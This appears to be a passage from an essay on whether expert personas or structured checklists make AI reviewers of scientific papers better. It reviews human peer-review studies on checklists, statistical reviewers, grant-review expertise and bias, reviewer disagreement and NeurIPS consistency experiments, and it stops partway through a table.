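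If good reviewers can't explain what they do, nobody can put it in a checklist. A model that has read enough expert criticism might still have learned it, and a persona could then bring out a skill that no instructions can describe. But the persona has to identify the people who have the skill, and "professor" doesn't identify them. Callaham and Tercier recommended studying how the best reviewers think while they read a manuscript. If that research succeeded, its results would look more like a structured prompt than a persona.

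Expert personas usually state the credentials that least predict review quality among human reviewers. Rank did not predict quality in any study that tested it separately, and leaders in the field did worst in Stossel's study. Statistical training predicts quality somewhat better, but the effect is small and Callaham and Tercier couldn't confirm it. **Calling an AI reviewer senior, renowned or a professor should therefore barely improve its detection rate, while calling it a statistician may help a little, mostly with errors of method.** A large gain from prestige alone, with no matching rise in false alarms, would count against this prediction.

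## Novice reviewers with a checklist, and added statisticians

Credentials hardly predict who reviews well, so review quality may depend more on what reviewers do with a manuscript. One way to test this is to give novices a detailed procedure and compare their reviews with those of established reviewers who are not given one.

### Beginners against the journals' own reviewers

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Most were doctors, and about two thirds had some training in appraising trials. Each read one manuscript, with instructions to spend no more than 30 minutes on it. The manuscripts were the original submissions of trials that 24 medical journals later published. Chauvin and colleagues also had the journal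 reviewers' reports on these submissions, so they could compare the two groups on the same papers.

The novices used COBPeer, an online tool that covers nine points. Eight come from CONSORT, the standard list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. They include how the researchers produced the random sequence, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, and what harms occurred. COBPeer splits each of these points into specific items, and the user marks each item as fully reported or not. If one item is missing, the whole point counts as incomplete.

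The ninth point is whether the authors switched their primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Researchers who choose this outcome after seeing the data can pick one that makes the treatment look good. The user checks for this by comparing the outcome in the manuscript with the one listed for the trial in a public register. Before starting, the novices also took an online training module with practice extracts and feedback.

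Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who extract and combine the results of many trials, supplied the answer key. They counted a point as incomplete only if the gap would be a real obstacle to their work.

| | Novices with COBPeer | Journals' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: detection rate | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Switched outcomes: detection rate | 61% | 11% |
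| Switched outcomes: specificity | 77% | 98% |

Each manuscript had only one novice reviewer but an average of 2.5 journal reviewers, who got credit as a group if any of them raised a point.

The novices caught far more gaps but also raised more false alarms. To see whether they were better at telling gaps from sound reporting, we can use Youden's index, which is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect reviewer scores 1, while a reviewer whose flags are unrelated to the real gaps scores 0, however many flags they raise.

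For incomplete reporting, the novices scored 0.86 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.47. The journals' reviewers scored 0.20 + 0.77 − 1 = −0.03, because they questioned 20% of the incomplete points and 23% of the complete ones. In the invented example of an AI reviewer with and without a persona, both prompts score 0.30, because the persona only made the reviewer more likely to flag points. The novices using COBPeer flagged more points than the journals' reviewers, but they were also much better at telling which points were incomplete.

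Checking nine points in each of 119 manuscripts required 1,071 judgements, and there was a real problem in 421 cases. The journals' reviewers raised 211 concerns, of which 80 (38%) were right. Picking points at random would have been right 39% of the time. The novices raised 593 concerns, and 59% were right.

### What the comparison leaves open

Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to judge each point. They wrote free-form reports and had the rest of the paper to think about, and if none of them mentioned harms, the researchers counted them as having judged the account of harms complete. This could largely explain why the detection rate was only 20%.

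The index is harder to explain this way, because reviewers who reliably noticed gaps but mentioned only one in four would still have questioned incomplete points more often than complete ones. Perhaps the reviewers were asking for useful details that a systematic reviewer doesn't need, and these requests counted as false alarms. The figures are also uncertain enough that the reviewers may have had a slight ability to tell incomplete points from complete ones. The safest reading is that reviewers don't make this check when left to themselves, though they may be able to.

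A second difficulty is that the novices had a tool, training and a single task all at once, and they knew they were in a study. The study didn't test novices without COBPeer or established reviewers with it. Professors using the tool might have beaten everyone. The results therefore can't show that inexperience is harmless, only that a procedure more than made up for it on this task.

The most serious limit is that the task is mainly to find gaps in reporting, which are easier to list than deep flaws. COBPeer's users check whether a paper explains how the researchers randomised patients, so a paper that fully describes a hopeless method would pass. The errors that the BMJ planted included biased randomisation, which a novice with a list of reporting items might well overlook. Switched outcomes are closer to a real flaw, because finding one means noticing that two documents disagree, much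 as a reader would have to notice that the abstract has 140 galaxies and the table has 14. The novices caught 22 of the 36 switches, and the journals' reviewers caught four.

### Where the false alarms came from

COBPeer worked very well on some points and hardly at all on others:

| Point | Novices: detection rate | Novices: false-positive rate | Novices: index | Journals' reviewers: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
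| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| How the random sequence was produced | 76% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| How the sequence was concealed | 82% | 28% | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Results for each outcome | 94% | 44% | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 23% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Definition of outcomes | 95% | 57% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Blinding | 57% | 24% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Flow of participants | 92% | 79% | 0.14 | −0.03 |
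| Harms | 97% | 92% | 0.06 | −0.15 |

On harms, the novices flagged nearly every manuscript, whether or not it had a gap, so an editor would have learned almost nothing from their flags. This is probably partly due to the rule that one missing item makes the whole point incomplete. If a point has five items and a novice wrongly marks each as missing 20% of the time, the novice will flag 67% of the complete accounts (1 − 0.8⁵). The systematic reviewers applied no such rule and asked only whether they could use the information provided. When Chauvin and colleagues had the systematic reviewers recheck all 372 false alarms from both groups, they changed their minds about eight.

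How well the novices understood each point also mattered. In the training module, they answered every question about trial registration correctly, and they did next best on the random sequence, its concealment and the results for each outcome. The same four points are at the top of the table, in the same order. The index is lowest for harms and the flow of participants, and the novices had got most of the training questions on those points wrong. People with a checklist know where to look, but they can still misjudge what they find.

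### Adding a statistician or suggesting a checklist

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers as usual. Random assignment determined whether it also went to a statistical reviewer and, separately, whether the clinical reviewers received a reporting checklist. Two evaluators who didn't know which papers had received which treatment scored each paper from one to five on 36 items, before and after review. The main analysis covered 115 papers.

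Adding a statistical reviewer increased the improvement in papers by 5.5 points on a scale from 36 to 180 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a checklist increased it by 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which could easily be chance. Papers that only clinicians had reviewed improved by about 4.6 points, so adding a statistician roughly doubled the improvement, though the change was still small relative to the scale.

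These confidence intervals look too narrow. A rough calculation from the number of papers and the spread of the improvements gives intervals nearly twice as wide, about 3 to 8 points for the statistician and −1 to 3 for the checklist. The statistician's interval still excludes zero. The checklist might have helped a little, but the trial was too imprecise to show it.

Cobo and colleagues point out that adding a statistician may have helped because of the statistical expertise or because the papers had a third reviewer. No group received a third clinician for comparison. The pattern of improvement favours expertise, because papers gained most on their quantitative methods, the clarity of their results and their study design, although their organisation and style improved too.

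This is compatible with the weak results for statistical training in the studies of editors' ratings. Those studies compared people who each reviewed a whole paper, whereas *Medicina Clínica* added someone to do a part of the job that the clinicians had probably left undone. The 39 statistical reviewers were all there to check the same part of the paper, but their credentials varied. Sixteen had a degree in statistics and 13 had one in medicine.

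### Why a suggestion fails

Reviewers for *Medicina Clínica* could easily ignore the checklist. The journal sent them one guideline with a standard letter and told them they could use one of several others if they preferred. It didn't ask them to fill anything in or report whether they had used one.

Later trials made the request more specific, with no more success. For *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed reviewers at seven journals a list of the ten most important and worst reported items, with a short description of each, and asked them to check that the manuscript covered them. Published trial reports adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers received the email and 66.6% when they didn't. A parallel experiment with trial protocols, the plans that researchers publish in advance, gave 46.1%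 and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials* (2022), Jones, Adams and colleagues looked up the primary outcome registered before each trial began themselves, and gave it to reviewers at 13 journals on a data sheet. The reviewers only had to compare it with the manuscript. Of the papers the journals then published, 40% had a primary outcome that matched a clearly defined one registered in advance, compared with 38% before the data sheets were introduced.

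COBPeer's novices caught 61% of switched outcomes with much the same information. The difference may arise because a suggestion improves a paper only if the reviewer is willing to read it, look for each item, write down what is missing and persuade the authors to add it. If half of the reviewers read the email, half of those make the checks and the authors fix half of what they report, only an eighth of the gaps will be fixed. In Speich's first trial, that would have raised completeness by about four percentage points, too little for the trial to detect reliably. Speich and colleagues suspect that unpaid reviewers already have too much to do, and note that reviewers may know the guidelines no better than the authors do.

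A tool that requires an answer to every question removes the first few of these steps. If users forget an item, they leave a visible blank. They also have to look for omissions, such as a missing account of harms, which ordinary reading doesn't encourage because there is nothing on the page to object to. Requiring answers also removes an ambiguity in free-form reports, where a reviewer who doesn't mention the random sequence may have checked it or may never have thought about it.

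Some of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Chauvin and colleagues counted the problems that reviewers flagged, while Speich and Jones looked at published papers, where an author or editor may have ignored a good comment. Two further trials are useful because in both, someone went through the items and the researchers then measured the revised papers.

In the first, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a PhD student with a background in statistics and two years' experience of working on reporting guidelines checked eight CONSORT items in manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*. Each manuscript's authors received a specific request for each missing piece of information, with an example of how to supply it. On average, their revised papers adequately reported 1.43 more of the eight items than papers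 that went through ordinary review (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). The size of the effect is uncertain because the study included only 24 manuscripts, but six of the nine papers revised after the student's check ended with a perfect score. The check took an average of 87 minutes per paper, which helps explain why busy reviewers don't volunteer for it.

The second trial, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011), also took place at *Medicina Clínica*. A senior statistician wrote an additional review of each paper, using the guideline for its type of study. Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers whose authors received this review, compared with 20% of the others. In the main comparison, the average gain on a five-point scale was 0.25 points larger with the additional review, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance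 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). Authors acted less fully on the statistician's requests than on those of the ordinary reviewers. Some of the requests probably came too late, since a sample size cannot be planned after the study is over.

### The pooled evidence

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the results of 22 randomised trials. Because the trials used different scales, they expressed each effect in standard deviations:

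| Change to peer review | Effect in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | What the trials measured |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistical reviewer | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.98) | Quality of the final paper |
| Using a checklist | 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61) | Quality of the final paper |
| Telling reviewers that others will learn their names | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | Quality of the review |
| Hiding the authors' names | 0.12 (−0.12 to 0.36) | Quality of the review |

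Bruce and colleagues found no effect of training on review quality. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.58 from adding a statistical reviewer means that a paper with one would outscore a paper without one about 66 times in 100.

The evidence in the top two rows is weaker than it looks. The same team ran both trials of statistical reviewers at *Medicina Clínica*, so Bruce and colleagues want them repeated elsewhere. The checklist row averages the journal's 2007 and 2011 trials, which hides a difference between them. In 2007, clinicians received a checklist they were free to ignore, and in 2011 a statistician worked through one.

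In 2023, Cochrane reviewed ten trials of reviewer training, counting reminder emails as training. Based on Speich's two trials, it has moderate confidence that the emails do little or nothing. It has low confidence in its estimate that training slightly improves error detection, which comes from a single trial. The figures for that estimate match those for the third paper in the BMJ's training trial, so they don't independently confirm that trial.

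An earlier analysis is somewhat more favourable. *Effects of Experimental Interventions to Improve the Biomedical Peer-Review Process* (Gaudino, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) found that changes aimed at reviewers improved review quality by 0.20 standard deviations and made reviewing take longer. But it combined measures as different as training reviewers and revealing their names, so an editor can't use the average to decide which one to adopt.

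None of the 22 trials that Bruce and colleagues collected randomly assigned papers to senior or junior reviewers. The argument that procedure matters more than status therefore rests on two kinds of evidence. Experiments show that some procedures work when somebody carries them out, while observational studies of reviewers' careers, which are weaker evidence, show that rank predicts almost nothing.

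### Imposing checks or conferring status

A prompt such as "You are a leading expert on clinical trials" resembles a journal's invitation to an eminent reviewer that doesn't say what to check. Adding "Bear the CONSORT guideline in mind" makes it similar to the Spanish journal's letter. The closest equivalent of COBPeer is a structured prompt that requires an answer to every question and the passage that supports each answer.

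Merely mentioning a guideline could work better on models than on human reviewers, because a model always receives its instructions and has no clinical work competing for its time. But a model can still produce a fluent review that covers only half of the checklist, and nobody will notice unless the prompt requires an answer for each item.

The false alarms should carry over to structured prompts as well. COBPeer's novices made 272 more correct flags than the journals' reviewers and 110 more wrong ones, or about five extra problems found for every two extra false alarms. That ratio could be much worse for a structured prompt with vague questions or a rule that any missing detail is a flaw. The experiments give no reason to expect a structured prompt to help find flaws missing from its list.

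The statisticians at *Medicina Clínica* probably helped because they examined what the clinicians had passed over. **A specialist persona should therefore help an AI reviewer only as far as it leads the model to make a check it would otherwise have skipped. A prompt that requires specific checks should raise the detection rate more than one that only tells the model it is an expert, though it should also raise false alarms somewhat.** The second prediction is wrong if a model given only an expert persona finds as many planted errors as one given specific checks, or if the checks raise the false-positive rate as much as the detection rate.

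## Subject knowledge and bias in grant and journal review

The best reason to consult an expert is their knowledge of the subject, which rank and checklists leave out. A reviewer who works on the same problem as the author knows which methods have failed before and which earlier results the paper should mention. The planted-error experiments hardly tested the value of subject knowledge, and the BMJ's papers were outside its reviewers' specialities. Grant review is a better test, because some of a proposal's reviewers know its topic much better than others do.

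### How Li separates knowledge from favouritism

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, committees of working scientists score grant applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. The committee members who know most about an application usually work in the same area, so they may want that area to get more money, or may see the applicant as a rival. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured how much these reviewers know and how much they favour their own area.

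The two have different effects on who gets funded. Favouritism helps every application from the reviewer's area, good or bad. Knowledge helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. With invented numbers:

| Chance of funding | Strong application | Weak application |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer close to the topic | 30% | 15% |
| Close reviewer, favouritism only | 35% | 20% |
| Close reviewer, better information only | 37% | 8% |
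| Close reviewer, both | 42% | 13% |

In simplified form, Li fits the equation

chance of funding = a + bQ + cR + dQR,

where Q is how far an application's quality lies above or below average, and R is 1 if a reviewer is close to the applicant's work and 0 if not. The coefficient c measures favouritism, and d measures how much more closely decisions follow quality when a close reviewer is present. Li also allows for how selective each committee was. Where the bar is high, a well-informed recommendation can get more applications over it even if the reviewer is perfectly fair.

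The equation needs a measure of quality that covers rejected applications too. In her 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li explains that applicants for the R01, the NIH's main project grant, need such advanced preliminary results that they often publish the work even if they don't get the grant. She therefore looked for papers on the proposal's topic that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations they later received.

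Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations from everybody, including committee members, and they probably also write better applications. To separate closeness from quality, Li used the difference between permanent committee members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones. Permanent members have more influence, partly because each gives a detailed first assessment of eight to ten applications, while a temporary member assesses one or two. The two groups are much alike as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members.

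The draft covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised an application's chance of funding by 3.1%, or from 21.4% to about 22.1% for an average application. Committees were biased in favour of these applicants, but they also judged the quality of their applications more accurately. The link between quality and the committee's decision was more than 50% stronger when at least one permanent member had cited the applicant.

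In the published paper, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. According to the American Economic Association's article *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

This is the best evidence in favour of experts so far, because it shows that they are more accurate and not just more critical. But the advantage is small, and reviewers' assessments predict a project's later performance weakly at best, according to a review of 105 papers, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018). Li's close reviewers also knew the applicant's earlier work well enough to cite it, in addition to knowing the topic.

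### When reviewers can't see the names

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) reports an experiment at an American medical school that isolated the effect of evaluators' subject knowledge. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, which drew 150 proposals. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals. Evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

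The team measured closeness with the subject keywords that librarians use to index medical papers. A professional librarian assigned keywords to each proposal, and the evaluators' own publications already had them. If p is the list of a proposal's keywords, written as ones and zeros, and e is the list of how often each keyword occurs in an evaluator's publications, their similarity is

p · e / (|p| |e|).

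This score is 0 if the lists share no keywords and approaches 1 as the evaluator's work concentrates on the proposal's exact topics. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked all evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

Evaluators whose expertise was closer to a proposal's subject gave lower scores. The strictest analysis compares scores for the same proposal and adjusts for how harsh each evaluator is in general. In that analysis, scores rose by 0.86 points from the closest pairing of evaluator and proposal to the most distant, about half of the standard deviation that remains after the same adjustments (1.7 points). Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to specialists receiving worse proposals.

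Boudreau and colleagues prefer the explanation that specialists notice more about a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are bad. This is plausible, since applicants promote a proposal's merits and leave its weaknesses for the reader to find. The scores did not fit the two other explanations the researchers considered. If distant evaluators were less sure, their scores should have been more scattered, and they weren't. If close evaluators were protecting their own interests, the effect should have been concentrated among the closest pairs of evaluator and proposal, or among proposals that were both close and novel enough to be a threat. Instead, scores rose steadily with distance, and novelty made no difference to the pattern.

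Other experiments suggest that evaluators also give more weight to other people's negative judgments than to their positive ones. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes 369 evaluators who saw other people's scores after giving their own. They were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones.

But Boudreau and colleagues didn't count the flaws evaluators noticed, so specialists might have seen the same flaws as everyone else and minded them more, or expected more from work in their own field. The closest evaluators' ranking of the 150 proposals differed from the ranking by all evaluators by about 32 places per proposal on average. This shows how much the choice of evaluator matters, but the study had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so we can't tell which ranking was better.

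The team recruited the school's most published researchers as evaluators. They averaged 101 publications each, so the expert persona "world-class medical researcher" would have fitted all of them. Their scores still depended on how well they knew the particular topic, and seniority did not change this effect. If specialists do see more flaws, the benefit comes from knowledge of a narrow area, which a title like "world-class medical researcher" doesn't specify.

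### When reviewers can see the names

Real funders usually tell reviewers who the applicant is. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson checked whether specialists remain harsher under those conditions. They analysed 1,450 reviews, two for each of 725 biomedical applications. The American Institute of Biological Sciences had collected the reviews for a funder between 2009 and 2012. Reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and rated their own expertise on its topic.

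Those who rated themselves more expert again gave worse scores. One standard deviation of extra expertise made the score 0.15 points worse, and the difference between the most and least expert reviewers was 0.84 points. Expertise explained only a small part of the disagreement between reviewers, however. Adding it to the analysis reduced the unexplained variance by between 2% and 3%. (Pairs of more expert reviewers also differed slightly more in their scores than less expert pairs did.)

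This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. The institute chose reviewers for their expertise, so about 90% of them placed themselves at the expert end of the scale, and there were no real outsiders for comparison. Self-ratings also mix knowledge with confidence. A reviewer who is sure they have found a serious flaw may feel more expert because of it, so the harsh judgement would explain the self-rating rather than the reverse.

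The effect of expertise depended on seniority, unlike in the blinded experiment. Among senior applicants, one standard deviation more expertise made a junior reviewer's score about 0.24 points worse and a senior reviewer's only 0.09 points worse. Senior applicants also received better scores overall. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers give more weight to an applicant's track record, and perhaps forgive weaknesses in the method when they know the person's work. The researchers had no measure of the applications' quality, so they can't tell whether this leniency was justified.

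### Why close reviewers help some applicants and hurt others

| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues | Gallo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could reviewers see the applicant's name? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who counts as close? | Reviewers who had cited the applicant | Reviewers whose publications had similar keywords | Reviewers who rated themselves expert |
| What did the study measure? | A committee's decision | One person's score | One person's score |
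| How did close reviewers differ? | More favourable and more accurate | Harsher | Harsher |
| Was there a separate measure of quality? | Later citations | No | No |

All three studies found that closeness changes judgements, but they disagree about the direction. Seeing the names can't be the whole explanation, because Gallo's reviewers saw them and the experts among them were still harsher. The definition of closeness probably matters more. Scientists tend to cite work they find useful, so a reviewer who has cited an applicant is likely to think well of that applicant already. Similar keywords carry no such approval, and two people with nearly identical keywords may each think the other's work is worthless. (Boudreau and colleagues describe Li's measure the wrong way round, as applicants citing committee members.)

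Committees also differ from individual reviewers because a specialist who likes an application can argue for it in the meeting, and colleagues who know less about the topic may follow. Neither of the other studies allowed discussion.

Knowing a topic may make reviewers more critical, while knowing and respecting the applicant may make them kinder. Gallo's results for senior reviewers fit this, although nobody has tested both effects in a single experiment.

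Of the three studies, only Li shows that close reviewers are better at telling good work from bad. The harsher scores in the other two could come from better detection of flaws or from a general tendency to score low. None of the studies counted errors, so the claim that specialists catch more of them is still an inference, though a sensible one.

### The same errors with a different result

Reviewers' expectations about a paper can also affect how many of its errors they report, even when their knowledge is the same. Emerson, Warme and colleagues tested this in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010). They wrote a fictitious report of a randomised trial and sent it to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, 210 of whom returned a review. Half of the reviewers received a version with a positive result, in which one treatment beat the other, and the rest received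 a version in which the treatments did equally well. The methods sections were identical, and both versions contained the same planted errors.

| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, on average | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods, out of 10 | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers found twice as many errors in the version with the disappointing result, and they gave its methods section lower marks even though the wording was identical in both versions. Each reviewer received one version at random, so the two groups should have had about the same knowledge, training and seniority. By comparison, the BMJ's home-study course raised the number of errors reviewers found by only about half.

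Like the BMJ's experiments, this one could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down. Reviewers who liked the paper may have noticed errors without mentioning them, and those who disliked it may have looked for errors to justify rejecting it. A wish to justify rejection can't easily explain the whole difference, because four in five reviewers of the disappointing version still recommended publication. If they reported no more errors than reviewers of the positive version, the remaining fifth must have reported an average of about 2.6 each, more than six times as many. It seems more likely that many reviewers read the disappointing version with a little more suspicion.

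Some extra suspicion is reasonable when a trial finds no difference, because it may have had too few patients to detect one. But a journal would want to know about a wrong number in either version. Even the suspicious reviewers found fewer than one error each on average, so suspicion alone didn't make them thorough.

An older experiment links the effect to reviewers' existing beliefs. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for a psychology journal to referee a manuscript about whether rewards undermine people's interest in an activity. The journal's reviewers were mostly behaviourists, who expect rewards to work. Every manuscript described the same procedure, but the results supported this view in some and contradicted it in others. Reviewers were strongly biased against the contradictory results and criticised the procedure much more severely in manuscripts that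 reported them.

Mahoney's manuscripts also contained a small, unintended inconsistency. About 25% of the reviewers who read supportive results pointed it out, compared with about 70% of those who read contradictory ones. The groups were small, since the 75 reviewers were spread over several versions, and an accident is weaker evidence than a planned test. Still, the pattern matches what Emerson and colleagues found in a planned test three decades later.

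Mahoney's reviewers were experts in the relevant theory, and the expectation that misled them came from that expertise. Something similar may happen in grant review. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that combined keywords in ways rarely seen in the medical literature, particularly to the most novel fifth. They suspect that experts misread ideas that don't fit what they know, though they concede that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average. Guthrie and colleagues consider bias against innovative research the best-supported complaint about how well grant review works.

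### Famous authors

An author's reputation can also shape a reviewer's expectations before they read the paper. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, tested this at a computer science conference where each submission went to four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) recount in *The present and future of peer review* that the reviewers who could see the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors (the odds of a favourable recommendation were multiplied by 1.63), top universities (1.58) and top companies (2.10).

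An odds ratio of 1.63 would raise a reviewer's chance of recommending a paper from 50% to 62%. The same four-reviewer design holds the paper constant, so better work by famous people can't explain the gap.

It is less clear that reputation changes which errors reviewers find. In Godlee's experiment at the BMJ, hiding the authors' names affected how many reviewers recommended rejection but not how many planted weaknesses they reported. Perhaps reviewers mostly forgive the flaws they notice when an author is famous, but look for more flaws when they dislike the result. However, the experiment used only one paper, and its authors may not have been famous enough to impress the reviewers.

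### Knowing what is wrong and looking for it

To report an error, a reviewer has to examine the relevant part of the paper and then recognise that something is wrong with it. Roughly,

chance of reporting an error = chance of checking × chance of recognising it once checked.

Subject knowledge mostly affects how likely a reviewer is to recognise a problem. Suppose the astrophysics paper relies on a method of measuring distances that later work has discredited. A specialist might recognise the problem 80% of the time and an outsider 10%, however carefully the outsider reads. Noticing the problem with the 140 galaxies depends mainly on whether the reviewer compares the abstract with the table.

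A reviewer's expectations mostly affect how likely they are to check. If an unwelcome result raises the chance of checking from 30% to 60%, the reviewer will catch twice as many errors of both kinds without knowing any more about the subject. The specialist's chance of catching the discredited method rises from 24% to 48%. The outsider's rises only from 3% to 6%, so suspicion is of little use to someone who is unlikely to recognise the problem.

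A persona can't give a model facts it never learned. Naming a narrow specialty might help the model retrieve the right facts, and the results from grant review suggest that "specialist in dwarf galaxies" is likely to work better than "world-class scientist". If the model lacks the facts, the user has to supply them, as COBPeer did by sending novices to the trial register.

A prompt can probably change how suspiciously a model reads without assigning it a persona. For example, the user could write "Assume that this paper contains serious errors, and find them". If models respond to this as reviewers respond to a disappointing result, they should report more real errors and more false ones. In terms of Li's equation, suspicion resembles favouritism in reverse because it lowers the reviewer's opinion of every paper. Neither Emerson's error counts nor the BMJ's include false alarms.

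An expert title has no predictable effect on how suspicious a reviewer is. Boudreau's specialists were harsher than outsiders, Gallo's senior experts were milder than junior ones, and Mahoney's behaviourists were harsh or mild depending on the paper's result. A model that imitates an expert might therefore also imitate the expert's loyalties. If it is told that it is a leading behaviourist, it might examine a paper that contradicts behaviourism closely but accept a flawed paper that supports it.

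Telling an AI reviewer to be sceptical should therefore change its detection rate more than giving it an expert title, though it will also cause more false alarms. An expert title that implies a school of thought should make the model more lenient towards errors in papers that agree with that school. The first prediction fails if expert titles raise detection as much as sceptical instructions do. To test the second, researchers could plant the same errors in papers with opposite conclusions, as Emerson and colleagues did, and compare detection rates with and without the title.

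## Why reviewers disagree, and what a panel gains from it

Journals and funders rarely rely on a single reviewer, and the reviewers they combine often disagree. A user can build a similar panel by giving several copies of one model different personas. The panel will find more flaws than any one copy would alone if the copies notice different flaws, but not if they all notice the same flaw and differ only in how harshly they judge it.

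### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of grant applications from four Norwegian funders, written between 2013 and 2024. They sort disagreement into three kinds, following *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein:

- Level noise comes from reviewers who score everything higher or lower than their colleagues do.
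- Pattern noise comes from a reviewer's reaction to particular work, such as one person's distrust of studies based on interviews.
- Occasion noise is the difference between the scores that one reviewer would give the same application on different days.

Suppose qualified reviewers would give an application 5 out of 7 on average, and one reviewer gives it 3. She might score everything half a point low (level), take off another point because she distrusts interviews (pattern), and take off the last half point because she read the application late at night (occasion).

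After excluding incomplete data and applications with too few comparable reviews, Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 89,284 reviews. For each one, they measured how far its score lay from the average that reviewers in the same role gave that application. The typical distance was 0.57 points on the seven-point scale. They then calculated where the variation in this distance came from:

| Source | Share of the variation |
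|---|---|
| Reviewers (some people are usually further from the average) | 3.1% |
| Applications (some divide their reviewers more) | 24.1% |
| Funding programmes | 0.5% |
| Funders | 17.0% |
| Residual (everything else) | 55.2% |

The funders' share is mostly an artifact of one small funder, the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers. Without it, the share drops to 0.5%.

The table describes distances from the average, so the 3.1% doesn't measure level noise. A reviewer who always scores a point too high is as far from the average as one who always scores a point too low. If all reviewers had biases of the same size, level noise could be large while the reviewers' share was zero. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore also removed each reviewer's general leniency or strictness from the scores. Disagreement fell by only about 1.5%, so level noise was small.

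Most of the disagreement must then be pattern and occasion noise, which arise when a particular person reads a particular application. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask reviewers to score the same application twice. The difference matters because pattern noise may reflect something a reviewer knows or values, while occasion noise is just chance.

AI reviewers can show all three kinds of noise. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so running one twice on the same paper produces two different reviews, which resembles occasion noise. A panel of a "harsh critic", a "kind mentor" and a "neutral referee" may add only level noise, since their scores will differ even if all three reviewers notice the same things.

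### Experts disagreed more

Hesselberg and colleagues registered 15 predictions before analysing the data, and only four held up. One that failed was that external reviewers, whom funders pick for their knowledge of an application's topic, would agree with each other more than ordinary panel members, who often score work outside their field. The external reviewers' scores were about 15% further apart.

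Experts may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ. But funders don't assign reviewers at random, and they may send the hardest applications to experts. The data also don't measure an application's true quality or record the flaws each reviewer found, so the extra disagreement doesn't show whether experts were better or worse at reviewing.

Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than those with a lighter role. Demographic variety made even less difference. Disagreement was about 2% lower on single-gender panels than on panels split evenly by gender, and about 1% higher for each standard deviation increase in age variety. If this carries over to models, varying the age and gender of the personas won't add much disagreement.

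### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice tested whether disagreement between reviewers changes decisions. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence reanalysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

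*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. For each selected paper, they recruited twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend a decision. They split these people at random into two committees and gave each committee its own copy of the paper. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed.

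| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
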